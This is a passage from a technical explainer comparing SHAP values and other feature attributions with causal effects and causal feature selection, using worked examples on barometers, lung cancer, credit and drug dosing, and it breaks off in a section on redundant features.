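# Do SHAP values and other feature attributions reveal causes? How they compare with causal feature selection

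## What are SHAP values, causal effects and causal feature selection?

SHAP values are numbers that divide a machine-learning model's prediction among its features, which are input variables such as a patient's age. They are the most prominent kind of feature attribution, a family of methods that score each feature's share in a prediction. Analysts use SHAP values to explain single predictions and to rank features by importance, and readers often take a high rank as a sign that the feature influences the real-world outcome. In causal feature selection, by contrast, the analyst first establishes which variables influence which, then chooses the model's inputs on that basis.

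### Three questions about a barometer

When the air pressure over a region drops, a barometer's reading falls and a storm soon follows. The example goes back to Jeffrey in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997). A model that takes the barometer reading as an input will forecast storms quite well. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the model will forecast a storm, but moving the needle won't cause one.

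There are three different things to ask about the barometer:

- What does the fitted model rely on? If a different reading goes in, a different forecast comes out, so this model relies on the barometer.
- What predicts the outcome? Storms are more common after low readings, so the barometer predicts them, whether or not any particular model uses it.
- What would change the outcome? Lower air pressure would bring more storms. A lower needle would not.

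These three questions can have different answers for the same feature, but they are easy to confuse because in simple cases the answer to all three is yes. Suppose a weather station has two barometers that always agree, and the model uses only one of them. The model does not rely on the other barometer, even though it predicts storms just as well. A model can also rely on a feature that predicts nothing in new data, if training fitted the model to a chance pattern.

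The word "cause" adds to the confusion because it can refer to what happens in the model or in the world the model describes. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, but they stress that this applies only to the technical system inside the computer. Outside the computer, the predicted outcome may cause the inputs, as when a disease causes the symptoms that a model uses to predict it.

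### How the Shapley value divides a prediction

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 to assess in advance a player's prospects in a game with several players, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central solution concept of cooperative game theory. To apply it to a model, we treat the features as the players and the prediction as what they jointly produce.

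Start with no feature known, where the best available figure is the model's average prediction. Then reveal the features one at a time. Each newly known feature moves the prediction up or down by some amount, and that amount usually depends on which features came before it. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could arrive. In symbols, for feature i among n features:

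φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The right-hand bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and n! orderings in total.

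Suppose a model with two features, A and B, predicts 10 when neither is known, 16 when only A is known, 12 when only B is known, and 20 when both are known. The features can become known in two orders, A first or B first.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 16 − 10 = 6 | 20 − 16 = 4 |
| B, then A | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 7 | 3 |

So A receives 7 and B receives 3, which add up to the difference between 10 and 20. A alone adds 6 and B alone adds 2, for a total of 8. The remaining 2 appears only when the model has both, and the averaging splits it evenly.

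Three features can be ordered in six ways, and twenty features form more than a million sets S to evaluate. Most models cannot run with some inputs left blank, so v(S) is usually defined as the average of the model's predictions over possible values of the unknown features. Those values are drawn either from their overall distribution (marginal Shapley values) or from their distribution given the known features (conditional Shapley values).

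Statisticians had used Shapley values on models for years before the method got its present name. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", and showed that six existing explanation methods share one form: a baseline plus one number per feature. They then proved that only one way of filling in those numbers satisfies three conditions:

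- the numbers add up to the prediction (local accuracy);
- a feature that is absent from the input receives zero (missingness);
- if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's number does not fall (consistency).

The Shapley value is the only solution. Lundberg and Lee also developed faster ways to approximate it. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) credit Lundberg and Lee's paper with starting the recent interest in Shapley values.

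If a model is linear and its features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average, as Lundberg and Lee note. Suppose a model adds 2 units of predicted demand per degree, and the average temperature is 15 degrees. Temperature's SHAP value is then 2 × (18 − 15) = 6 on an 18-degree day and 0 on a 15-degree day, although the model uses temperature in the same way on both days.

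These values are all local, meaning each belongs to one prediction. To rank features over a whole dataset, analysts usually average each feature's SHAP values, ignoring their signs. This mean absolute value is the feature's importance score. Suppose that over four days A receives 7, −5, 1 and −3, while B receives 3, 3, −3 and −3. The plain averages are both zero, but the mean absolute values are 4 and 3, so A ranks above B. The score leaves out the direction of the contributions and doesn't show whether they came from a few extreme days or from all of them.

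### What an intervention is

Observed frequencies alone cannot show what would change the outcome, so that question needs different tools. Suppose pressure is low on 30% of days, a storm follows on 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days, and the barometer is always right. Then the chance of a storm is 60% when the needle is down and 5% when it is up.

If a coin toss sets the needle each morning, pressure is low on 30% of days whether the needle is up or down. The chance of a storm is therefore 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5% in both cases.

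Setting a variable from outside in this way is called an intervention and is usually written do(X = x). In the example, P(storm | needle down) = 60% but P(storm | do(needle = down)) = 21.5%. A feature's causal effect is the change in the outcome's distribution when an intervention sets the feature to a different value. For the needle, that change is zero, although the observed data show a difference of 55 percentage points.

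The coin toss matters because a proper intervention has to be independent of the other causes of the outcome. It also has to affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes two cases, each of which breaks one of these conditions. In the first, an experimenter looks at the air pressure and then freely chooses to set the dial to match, so the dial and the storms stay correlated even though the dial has no effect on them. In the second, a drug has no effect of its own, but people who take it recover faster because being given it produces a placebo effect.

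### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A influences B directly, which is to say through no other variable in the diagram. A direct cause can therefore become an indirect one when variables are added to the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. No chain of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself.

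On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable and leaves the other arrows alone. The same encyclopedia entry uses the example of a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas and the igniter, and the meat depends on the flame. Someone who pours kerosene on the grill and lights it with a match intervenes on the flame. This changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level, because changes travel only forwards along the arrows.

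One diagram can illustrate the remaining terms. *Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with lung cancer as the outcome to predict, to which we add one variable, the price of cigarettes. Smoking and genetics have arrows to lung cancer, which has arrows to coughing and fatigue. Allergy also has an arrow to coughing, smoking has another to yellow fingers, and the price of cigarettes has an arrow to smoking.

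Smoking and genetics are causal parents of lung cancer because each has an arrow directly into it. Smoking is also a confounder for yellow fingers and lung cancer. It influences both, so they occur together even though neither affects the other. Air pressure is likewise a confounder for the barometer and the storm. Smoking is a mediator between price and lung cancer because price affects the disease only through smoking. Coughing and fatigue are anti-causal features, meaning that the outcome influences them.

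Coughing is also a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, here from lung cancer and allergy. Martin and Haufe (2026) explain in *cc-Shapley* that holding a mediator or a confounder fixed blocks the association that passes through it, while holding a collider fixed can create a new association.

Suppose, for example, that 1% of people have lung cancer and 20% have an allergy, that the two are independent, and that each always causes coughing, which has no other cause. Knowing only whether someone has an allergy leaves their chance of cancer at 1%. Among people who cough, the chance is about 4.8%. If someone who coughs has an allergy, the chance is 1%, because the allergy already explains the cough. If they have no allergy, it is 100%. So allergy does not influence cancer or predict it on its own, but it is very useful for predicting cancer once we know whether the person coughs.

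### The Markov boundary

Which of these features does a model need if it is to predict lung cancer as well as possible? The graph gives an answer. A causal graph lets us write the probability of any full set of values as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents. To find the probability of cancer given everything else, only the factors that mention cancer matter, and the others cancel out:

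P(cancer | all other variables) ∝ P(cancer | smoking, genetics) × P(coughing | cancer, allergy) × P(fatigue | cancer)

The five features on the right are smoking, genetics, coughing, fatigue and allergy. They are the outcome's parents, its children, and the other parents of its children. This set is called the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. Yellow fingers and the price of cigarettes are left out because they add no information about the outcome once smoking is known.

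| Feature | Predicts lung cancer on its own | Changing it would change the risk | Causal parent | In the Markov boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Genetics | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cigarette price | yes | yes | no | no |
| Yellow fingers | yes | no | no | no |
| Coughing | yes | no | no | yes |
| Fatigue | yes | no | no | yes |
| Allergy | no | no | no | yes |

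Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 under the name "Markov blanket", and researchers still define the term differently. Yu and colleagues define a blanket as any set that makes the remaining variables uninformative, so the set of all features is a blanket, and only the smallest blanket is the boundary. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) uses "blanket" to mean the smallest set.

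The result rests on assumptions, including faithfulness and causal sufficiency. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data follows from the graph, so no two influences happen to cancel exactly. Causal sufficiency means that the data include every common cause of two or more of the variables. If the dataset records air pressure, the barometer adds no further information about the storm and falls outside the boundary. If the dataset omits air pressure, causal sufficiency fails. The barometer is then the only record of the pressure, so the smallest sufficient set has to include it even though it has no effect on the weather.

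Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, prove under assumptions of this kind that the boundary loses no predictive information, and that every other set with this property contains it. They also point out that the full set of features loses nothing either. So in principle, the boundary's only advantage is that it is smaller, and whether a smaller set helps a real model with limited data has to be measured.

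### Causal feature selection and its two targets

Causal feature selection chooses a model's inputs by their place in a causal graph, keeping either the outcome's causal parents or its Markov boundary.

In the lung cancer example, the parents are smoking and genetics. A model that uses only these two contains only direct causes, but it ignores coughing and fatigue, which could help a doctor assess a patient who may already be ill. The boundary includes these symptoms too, along with allergy, which only helps interpret the cough. This makes the boundary the natural choice for the best prediction, but a feature in it does not necessarily influence the outcome. A feature can also influence the outcome without being a parent. Cigarette price is not a parent because its whole effect runs through smoking, yet raising it would lower the cancer rate.

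Koller and Sahami introduced the Markov boundary to feature selection in 1996. Yu and colleagues describe later algorithms as looking for either the whole boundary or part of it. That part is often the outcome's parents and children together, so "causal features" in this literature can include effects of the outcome.

Forecasting changes which features to select, because the effects of tomorrow's outcome do not exist yet when the model has to run. For time series, *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (2025), a paper on household electricity demand, therefore selects only the outcome's direct parents, both earlier and simultaneous, whose values are available when the prediction is made.

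## What does a SHAP value say about the fitted model, and how reliably?

A Shapley value depends on v(S), the prediction when only the features in S are known. To compute v(S) from a fitted model, an analyst must choose a rule, called the value function, for filling in the other features. Two analysts who explain the same prediction of the same model with different value functions will get different SHAP values, and both may have calculated correctly.

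### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Suppose a model uses age and blood pressure, and we need v for age alone to explain its prediction for a 70-year-old. For the marginal version, we take every patient in the dataset, overwrite the age with 70, leave the blood pressure as it is, and average the model's predictions. For the conditional version, we average only over patients who really are 70, and their blood pressure tends to be higher than other people's. In symbols:

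Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, x is the case we want to explain, X is a random case from the data, and R is the set of features outside S. The two versions agree when the features are independent of each other.

Sarpong and Commey's survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), lists a third option, which is to take the missing values from one fixed reference case, such as the average patient. They say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

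For example, say two features, x₁ and x₂, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The model outputs x₂ and does not use x₁. We want to explain its output when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.5.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0.8 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The versions differ only when we know x₁ alone. The marginal version then averages x₂ over all cases and gets 0. The conditional version averages x₂ over cases with x₁ = 1, where it tends to be high, and gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two possible orders gives the Shapley values:

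| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½[(0 − 0) + (1.5 − 1.5)] = 0 | ½[(1.5 − 0) + (1.5 − 0)] = 1.5 |
| Conditional | ½[(0.8 − 0) + (1.5 − 1.5)] = 0.4 | ½[(1.5 − 0) + (1.5 − 0.8)] = 1.1 |

Both pairs add up to 1.5, but the conditional version assigns x₁ more than a quarter of the total, even though the model's output doesn't depend on x₁. Over the whole dataset, the conditional importance scores are about 0.32 for x₁ and 0.58 for x₂, so x₁ would look more than half as important as the only feature the model uses.

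Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for a linear model with coefficients β₁ and β₂, where the features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional value of x₁ is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The term β₁x₁ is the marginal value. The rest is credit transferred between the two features, which is zero when they are uncorrelated.

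A standard property of the Shapley value is that a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that this property applies to the value function, not to the model. x₁ has no effect on the model's calculation, but learning it moves the conditional v from 0 to 0.8, so x₁ can receive 0.4 without violating the property.

### The argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues hold that the marginal version is correct. They distinguish a patient's true blood pressure from the number typed into the computer. The two normally agree, but typing a different number would change the model's output without changing the patient. In a causal graph of this set-up, each true feature has an arrow to its input, and each input has an arrow to the output. There are no arrows between inputs.

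Now suppose we intervene on the inputs in S and set them to x_S. This cuts the arrows that come from the true features. The remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, whatever we typed, so the average output is

E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

which is exactly the marginal value function. Conditioning on X_S = x_S has a further consequence. It restricts the average to cases where the other inputs have the values that usually go with x_S, and the features in S then get credit for what those other inputs do. In the extreme case that Janzing and colleagues describe, two yes/no features always agree and the model returns the first one. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average, and the conditional version gives 0.25 to each feature.

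Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they assumed the features were independent and calculated the marginal version as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation is the correct quantity, and they warn other researchers against "improving" it. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, describe the marginal version as dominant in recent work and in the most popular software.

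Because of this argument, many sources call marginal values "interventional", a label that is easy to misread. The intervention changes a number fed to the model, and the outcome is the model's output. In the storm model, the barometer gets a large marginal value because typing in a low reading changes the forecast, although moving the real needle wouldn't change the weather. The only causal fact in the calculation is that a model's inputs determine its output. That is true of every model, so it isn't evidence of how needles, air pressure and storms affect each other. If the barometer is always right, we could relabel its column "air pressure" and every SHAP value would stay the same.

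Rozenfeld goes further than Janzing and colleagues and calls the conditional version fundamentally unsound. Suppose we used a version of Shapley values that takes a causal graph into account. If x₁ influenced x₂ in the world, the values in the example would be 0.8 for x₁ and 0.7 for x₂. If x₂ influenced x₁ instead, they would be 0 and 1.5. The conditional values, 0.4 and 1.1, are the averages of these two results. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional averaging treats every correlation as a causal influence that runs both ways. This is a serious objection to reading conditional values as effects, but a much weaker one to using them to find out which features carry information.

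### The argument for conditional values

Defenders of the conditional version want to measure information. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, counts Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues among these defenders, and regards the two versions as measuring different quantities. The marginal version measures how the output changes when we alter an input, while the conditional version measures how much information a feature gives about the output in data like those we have. Rozenfeld quotes earlier labels for this contrast, "true to the model" and "true to the data".

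The conditional version is clearly better for some uses. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, mention redlining, where lenders refuse loans by neighbourhood and the neighbourhood stands in for race. A lending model may use an applicant's postcode and ignore race. Race then has a marginal value of exactly zero, which an auditor could mistake for evidence that the model doesn't discriminate. Its conditional value will generally not be zero, because race helps to predict the postcode and therefore the model's decision.

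Kumar and colleagues also object that when features are correlated, the marginal version overwrites some of them and so produces cases that could never occur. Suppose a dataset has features X₁ and X₂ and an engineered feature X₃ = X₁ × X₂. To calculate v for X₁ and X₂, the marginal version keeps those two and draws X₃ from other rows, so X₃ almost never equals the product. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. No training case looked like this, so the model's output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate, and such outputs are used to calculate the SHAP values of ordinary cases.

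Someone could exploit the artificial cases that the SHAP software generates to hide a model's discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial ones. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

The conditional version avoids impossible cases but is harder to estimate. With d features, an analyst has to estimate conditional distributions for 2^d sets S from limited data. In the medical example, few patients may be exactly 70, and fewer still will match on five features at once. The analyst therefore needs a separate model of how the features depend on each other, and its errors affect the explanation of the original model. TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree-based models, originally approximated the conditional distributions by counting how many training cases fall into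 each leaf of a tree. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the trees hold no information about features they don't use, so this approximation gives such features no credit, even if they are good proxies. Recent releases use the marginal version by default, according to Gnasso, so studies that all report "SHAP values" may have computed different quantities.

Conditional values also change when someone adds a redundant column. In the earlier example, A adds 6 before B and 8 after it, so A gets 7 and B gets 3. Now add a feature C that is an exact copy of B, and leave the predictions unchanged. By the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive, A gets (1/3) × 6 + (2/3) × 8 = 7.33, and B and C get 1.33 each. B loses more than half its value, and B and C together get 2.67, less than B had alone. Kumar and colleagues note that this could affect a fairness audit, because if B is a sensitive feature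 and C is a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly, B's score depends on whether the auditor counts C as a separate feature.

They describe the choice between the versions as a catch-22. Rozenfeld disagrees, arguing that impossible inputs are a practical problem that better data or better-behaved models can reduce, whereas the conditional version is flawed in principle. Gnasso considers impossible inputs a real drawback. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 audit of Shapley methods with human analysts, the analysts rated a different variant the clearest. That variant draws every missing feature separately, which breaks even the correlations among the missing features and makes impossible inputs more common.

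The marginal version is the better choice for showing what a fitted model relies on, because it always gives zero to a feature the model ignores. That guarantee doesn't cover the features the model does use. If those are strongly correlated, their scores partly describe how the model treats inputs that will never occur.

### What a score reveals about small changes

Suppose a credit model gives an applicant's income a SHAP value of +0.2. It is natural to conclude that a slightly higher income would raise the score. Likewise, a value near zero seems to mean that income makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither conclusion follows. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

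- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have these two properties. The theorem also requires a rich class of possible models. For any behaviour we choose in the applicant's neighbourhood, the class must include models that behave that way there and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models don't. Some of the data that define the average must also lie outside the neighbourhood.

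Under these conditions, pick any two behaviours near the applicant, such as a score that rises with income and a score that falls with it. Then consider any rule that uses only the attribution to decide which behaviour the model has. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both terms refer to the worst case over all models in the class. A rule that ignores the model and tosses a coin does just as well.

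The proof constructs models that behave differently near the applicant but give the same attribution. If a model depends on income alone, completeness and linearity fix income's attribution at the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose the score is 0.6 at the applicant's income of 50,000 and averages 0.4 over all applicants, so the attribution is 0.2. At 55,000, the score rises to 0.7 in one model and drops to 0.5 in another. Most applicants earn less than 50,000 or more than 55,000, and we can adjust their scores until both models average 0.4. Income then has an attribution of 0.2 in both models, although the applicant should get opposite advice. The same method can produce two models that behave identically near the applicant but give very different attributions.

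Conditional values aren't linear in this sense when features are correlated. In the earlier example, the model depends only on x₂, but x₂ gets 1.1 instead of the 1.5 that linearity requires. The theorem still applies to conditional values when features are independent, because the two versions are then the same.

Because a worst-case theorem may not describe real models, Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random. Under mild conditions on the data, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. For each, they trained ten neural networks from different random starts and picked 20 test cases, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and measured how the output changed. They tested whether attributions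 could show which direction of change in a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both tasks. Methods that look only at the model's behaviour close to the case, such as taking its gradient, could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

They propose stating the task exactly and then querying the model. To find out whether a higher income would help this applicant, one can enter a range of higher incomes and compare the scores. Their experiments obtained the ground truth this way, using 20 altered copies of each case. The check takes little computation for one feature. It can also produce unrealistic cases if income changes while the features correlated with it stay fixed, but small changes reduce this problem.

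The +0.2 is still a correct comparison of the applicant with the average. Problems arise when people use it for something else, and Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example. Liu and colleagues studied which eligibility rules for clinical trials could be relaxed, and took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that a value close to zero can't establish this without further assumptions.

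### When the deciding feature scores zero

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have made a related criticism in a series of papers since 2023. They construct models so simple that it is obvious which feature determines the prediction, and show that SHAP assigns that feature a value of zero. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an example with two features, whose four combinations of values are equally likely.

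| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model outputs 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 regardless of x₂. Yet for this input, x₁ has a SHAP value of 0 and x₂ has a SHAP value of 0.5.

The SHAP value of x₁ is zero because its two contributions cancel. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from the average of 0.5 to 1, a contribution of +0.5. Once we know that x₂ = 1, learning x₁ lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, a contribution of −0.5. Learning x₂ first raises the expected output by 1, and learning it second changes nothing, so its SHAP value is 0.5. The features are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values.

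In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang describe a model that predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student at a college will take up. It predicts one for every honours student. For other students it predicts none, unless they study arts, in which case it predicts four for those from non-urban homes and seven for those from urban homes. Consider an honours student from an urban home who studies science. Her honours status alone guarantees the prediction of one activity, yet its SHAP value is 0, while her field of study gets −0.5 and her home gets 0.08. Lowering the predictions for non-honours arts students from four and seven to two and three raises the value for her honours status to 0.28 and makes it rank first, even though the model treats honours students exactly as before.

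Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes/no function of four yes/no features to see how common such problems are. More than 99% of the functions had at least one of the faults on their list. None had the complete reversal in the college example, where the deciding feature gets zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score, because that requires features or outputs with more than two values. They also report that for classifiers with more features, importance measures from the SHAP software have almost no correlation with exactly computed SHAP scores. That would be a failure of the approximation, in addition to any fault in the definition.

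They use a logical definition of relevance, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. SHAP instead measures how far each piece of information moves the expected output away from the average. A zero for x₁ is correct by that standard, but the examples show that "importance" in the SHAP sense can differ from what most people would mean by the word, even for a model with two inputs. The cancellation is specific to single predictions, and x₁ still has some importance in a ranking for the whole dataset, because the mean absolute SHAP values over all four cases in the table are 0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

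The machine-learning community's response has been mixed. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) discloses that it was rejected by NeurIPS, the conference where Lundberg and Lee had presented SHAP, and recommends that readers look at the public reviews. Marques-Silva and his fellow critics now locate the fault in the value function. They keep the Shapley formula but replace the average prediction with a value function based on the logical notion of an explanation. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, presents this line of work at AAAI, another leading AI conference. The repair gives up SHAP's original aim of dividing the gap between a prediction and the average, so it is better seen as a different measure than as a more accurate SHAP.

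### Correlated features and retrained models

The discussion so far assumes a fixed model. But an analyst could have trained a slightly different one, for instance by starting from another random seed. When features are strongly correlated, models that rely on them very differently can fit the data about equally well.

Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, and the two features have the same spread and a correlation of 0.95. One training run might produce the model 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and another might produce 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. The two models are equally accurate, each with a mean squared error below 1% of the outcome's variance. The marginal importance scores correctly describe each model, but the score of x₁ is three times that of x₂ in the first and a third of it in the second.

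Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. They would like a feature ranking to be

- **faithful:** if a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking does too;
- **stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training could produce;
- **complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

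"Complete" does not refer here to attributions that add up to the prediction. Caraker and colleagues also wrongly describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, because SHAP has both.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the possible models include some that rank two features in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features above the other, say x₁ above x₂. If the ranking is stable, x₁ stays above x₂ for every model. But at least one model gives x₂ the higher score, and a faithful ranking has to put x₂ above x₁ for that model, so a complete and stable ranking can't also be faithful.

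Caraker and colleagues show that such opposing models exist whenever two features play symmetrical roles in the data and the type of model has no built-in preference between them. Swapping the features' roles in any model that gives them unequal scores produces a new model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. If the training procedure is symmetrical too, each ranking comes up half the time. Real features are rarely perfectly symmetrical, but in a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

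The type of model affects how lopsided the scores become:

- Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others.
- Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Whichever feature the first tree happens to choose absorbs most of the shared signal, and less is left for its twin.
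- The trees in a random forest train independently, so the differences even out as their number grows.

For boosting, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the favoured feature and its twin, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives about 5.3, but the ratios in their simulations were much smaller, about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. At a correlation of 0.3 the formula gives 1.1, and the simulated ratios were slightly higher, about 1.3 and 1.2. Caraker and colleagues treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and the impossibility theorem doesn't depend on it.

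They avoid the problem by giving up completeness. They train at least 25 models with different seeds and average the importance scores, so features with symmetrical roles tie. In their tests, the share of rankings that flip fell below 1%. Switching to conditional SHAP values doesn't solve the problem when the features have equal causal effects.

Whether to average depends on why someone wants the ranking. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are often strongly correlated. If a bank has to tell an applicant why its model turned her down, the relevant scores are those of the model it used, even if another seed would have produced a different reason. The applicant may reasonably object to that, but her complaint is about the model and would stand without SHAP. The ranking from a single model is close to worthless, however,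 for a researcher who wants to know which of the two variables better predicts default.

### Confidence intervals for importance scores

The training data are a sample, and a different sample would have given different importance scores. SHAP software normally reports these scores without a margin of error. Two papers from 2026 provide margins of error for different versions of the score.

Whitehouse and colleagues construct confidence intervals for the mean absolute marginal SHAP value. They estimate this value for the true regression function, which gives the average outcome for each combination of feature values, rather than for any fitted model. Of the three questions about the barometer, their estimate therefore addresses what predicts the outcome rather than what a model relies on.

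Fitting a model, computing its mean absolute SHAP values and adding a standard error fails because the model's errors carry over into the score. They would be negligible only if they shrank faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grew, and no realistic learning method achieves that. Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the regression. Small errors then largely cancel, so roughly speaking they only need to shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4). With 10,000 cases, the first rate corresponds to an error of 0.01 and the second to an error of 0.1.

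The absolute value causes a further difficulty because it has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative, and many features will have SHAP values of exactly zero for part of the population. Whitehouse and colleagues replace the kink with a smooth curve that gets closer to the absolute value as the sample grows.

The method also assumes that any mix of one person's features with another's could occur in the population. This assumption fails for the engineered product X₃ = X₁ × X₂ and for drivers under 16. The impossible inputs that Kumar and colleagues criticized are therefore also a statistical problem, because the data contain no information about outcomes for people who cannot exist.

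Gnasso's intervals are for a conditional score, which measures how much each feature helps reduce the squared error in predicting the model's output. In a test with 500 cases and five features, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of 100 repetitions, depending on the feature. The features were independent, which is the easy case because the conditional and marginal value functions are then the same. With correlated features, the result depends on the analyst's model of how they are related. If that model is wrong, the interval centers on the wrong value, and Gnasso derives a limit on the error.

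More data will narrow any of these intervals without changing what the score means. If a dataset records barometer readings and storms but not air pressure, the barometer's importance score will be well above zero in a large enough sample, with a very small margin of error.

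## Why can a feature score high without affecting the outcome, or low while affecting it?

The barometer scores high because air pressure, which is not in the dataset, affects both its reading and the weather. This is hidden confounding, one of five mechanisms that can make a feature's score differ from its causal effect. The others are redundancy, reverse causation, mediation and suppression. All five can occur even when the model predicts as well as its inputs allow and the SHAP values are exact.

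In the linear examples below, every variable has an average of zero. A feature's marginal SHAP value is then its coefficient times its value.

### Hidden confounding

Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients. The dose is X = U + e, where U is the severity of the illness and e is everything else that affects the dose. U and e are independent, each with a variance of 1. Recovery is Y = X − 3U, so one more unit of the drug improves recovery by 1, and one more unit of severity at the same dose worsens it by 3. The dataset records dose and recovery but not severity.

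The variance of X is 2, and its covariance with U is 1. The best linear prediction of recovery from the dose therefore has the slope

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = (2 − 3 × 1) / 2 = −0.5

A patient whose dose is 2 units above average gets a SHAP value of −1 for dose. But if doctors set everyone's dose 2 units above the current average, recovery would improve by 2. Someone who read the SHAP value as the effect of the dose would cut doses and make patients worse.

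Confounding can also hide an effect. If one unit of severity worsens recovery by k instead of 3, the slope is 1 − k/2. At k = 2, the slope and the drug's score are both zero, although the drug's effect is still +1. An exact zero would be a coincidence, but any k close to 2 gives a low score.

If the dataset included severity, the model would recover the true coefficients of +1 and −3. Without it, the drug looks mildly harmful. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the familiar example of ice cream sales, which predict drownings because hot days increase both.

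### Redundancy

A car's tyre wear is Y = 2X, where X is the distance driven. The dataset also contains V, the odometer reading, which always equals X. Winding back the odometer doesn't restore the tyres, so V has no effect on Y.

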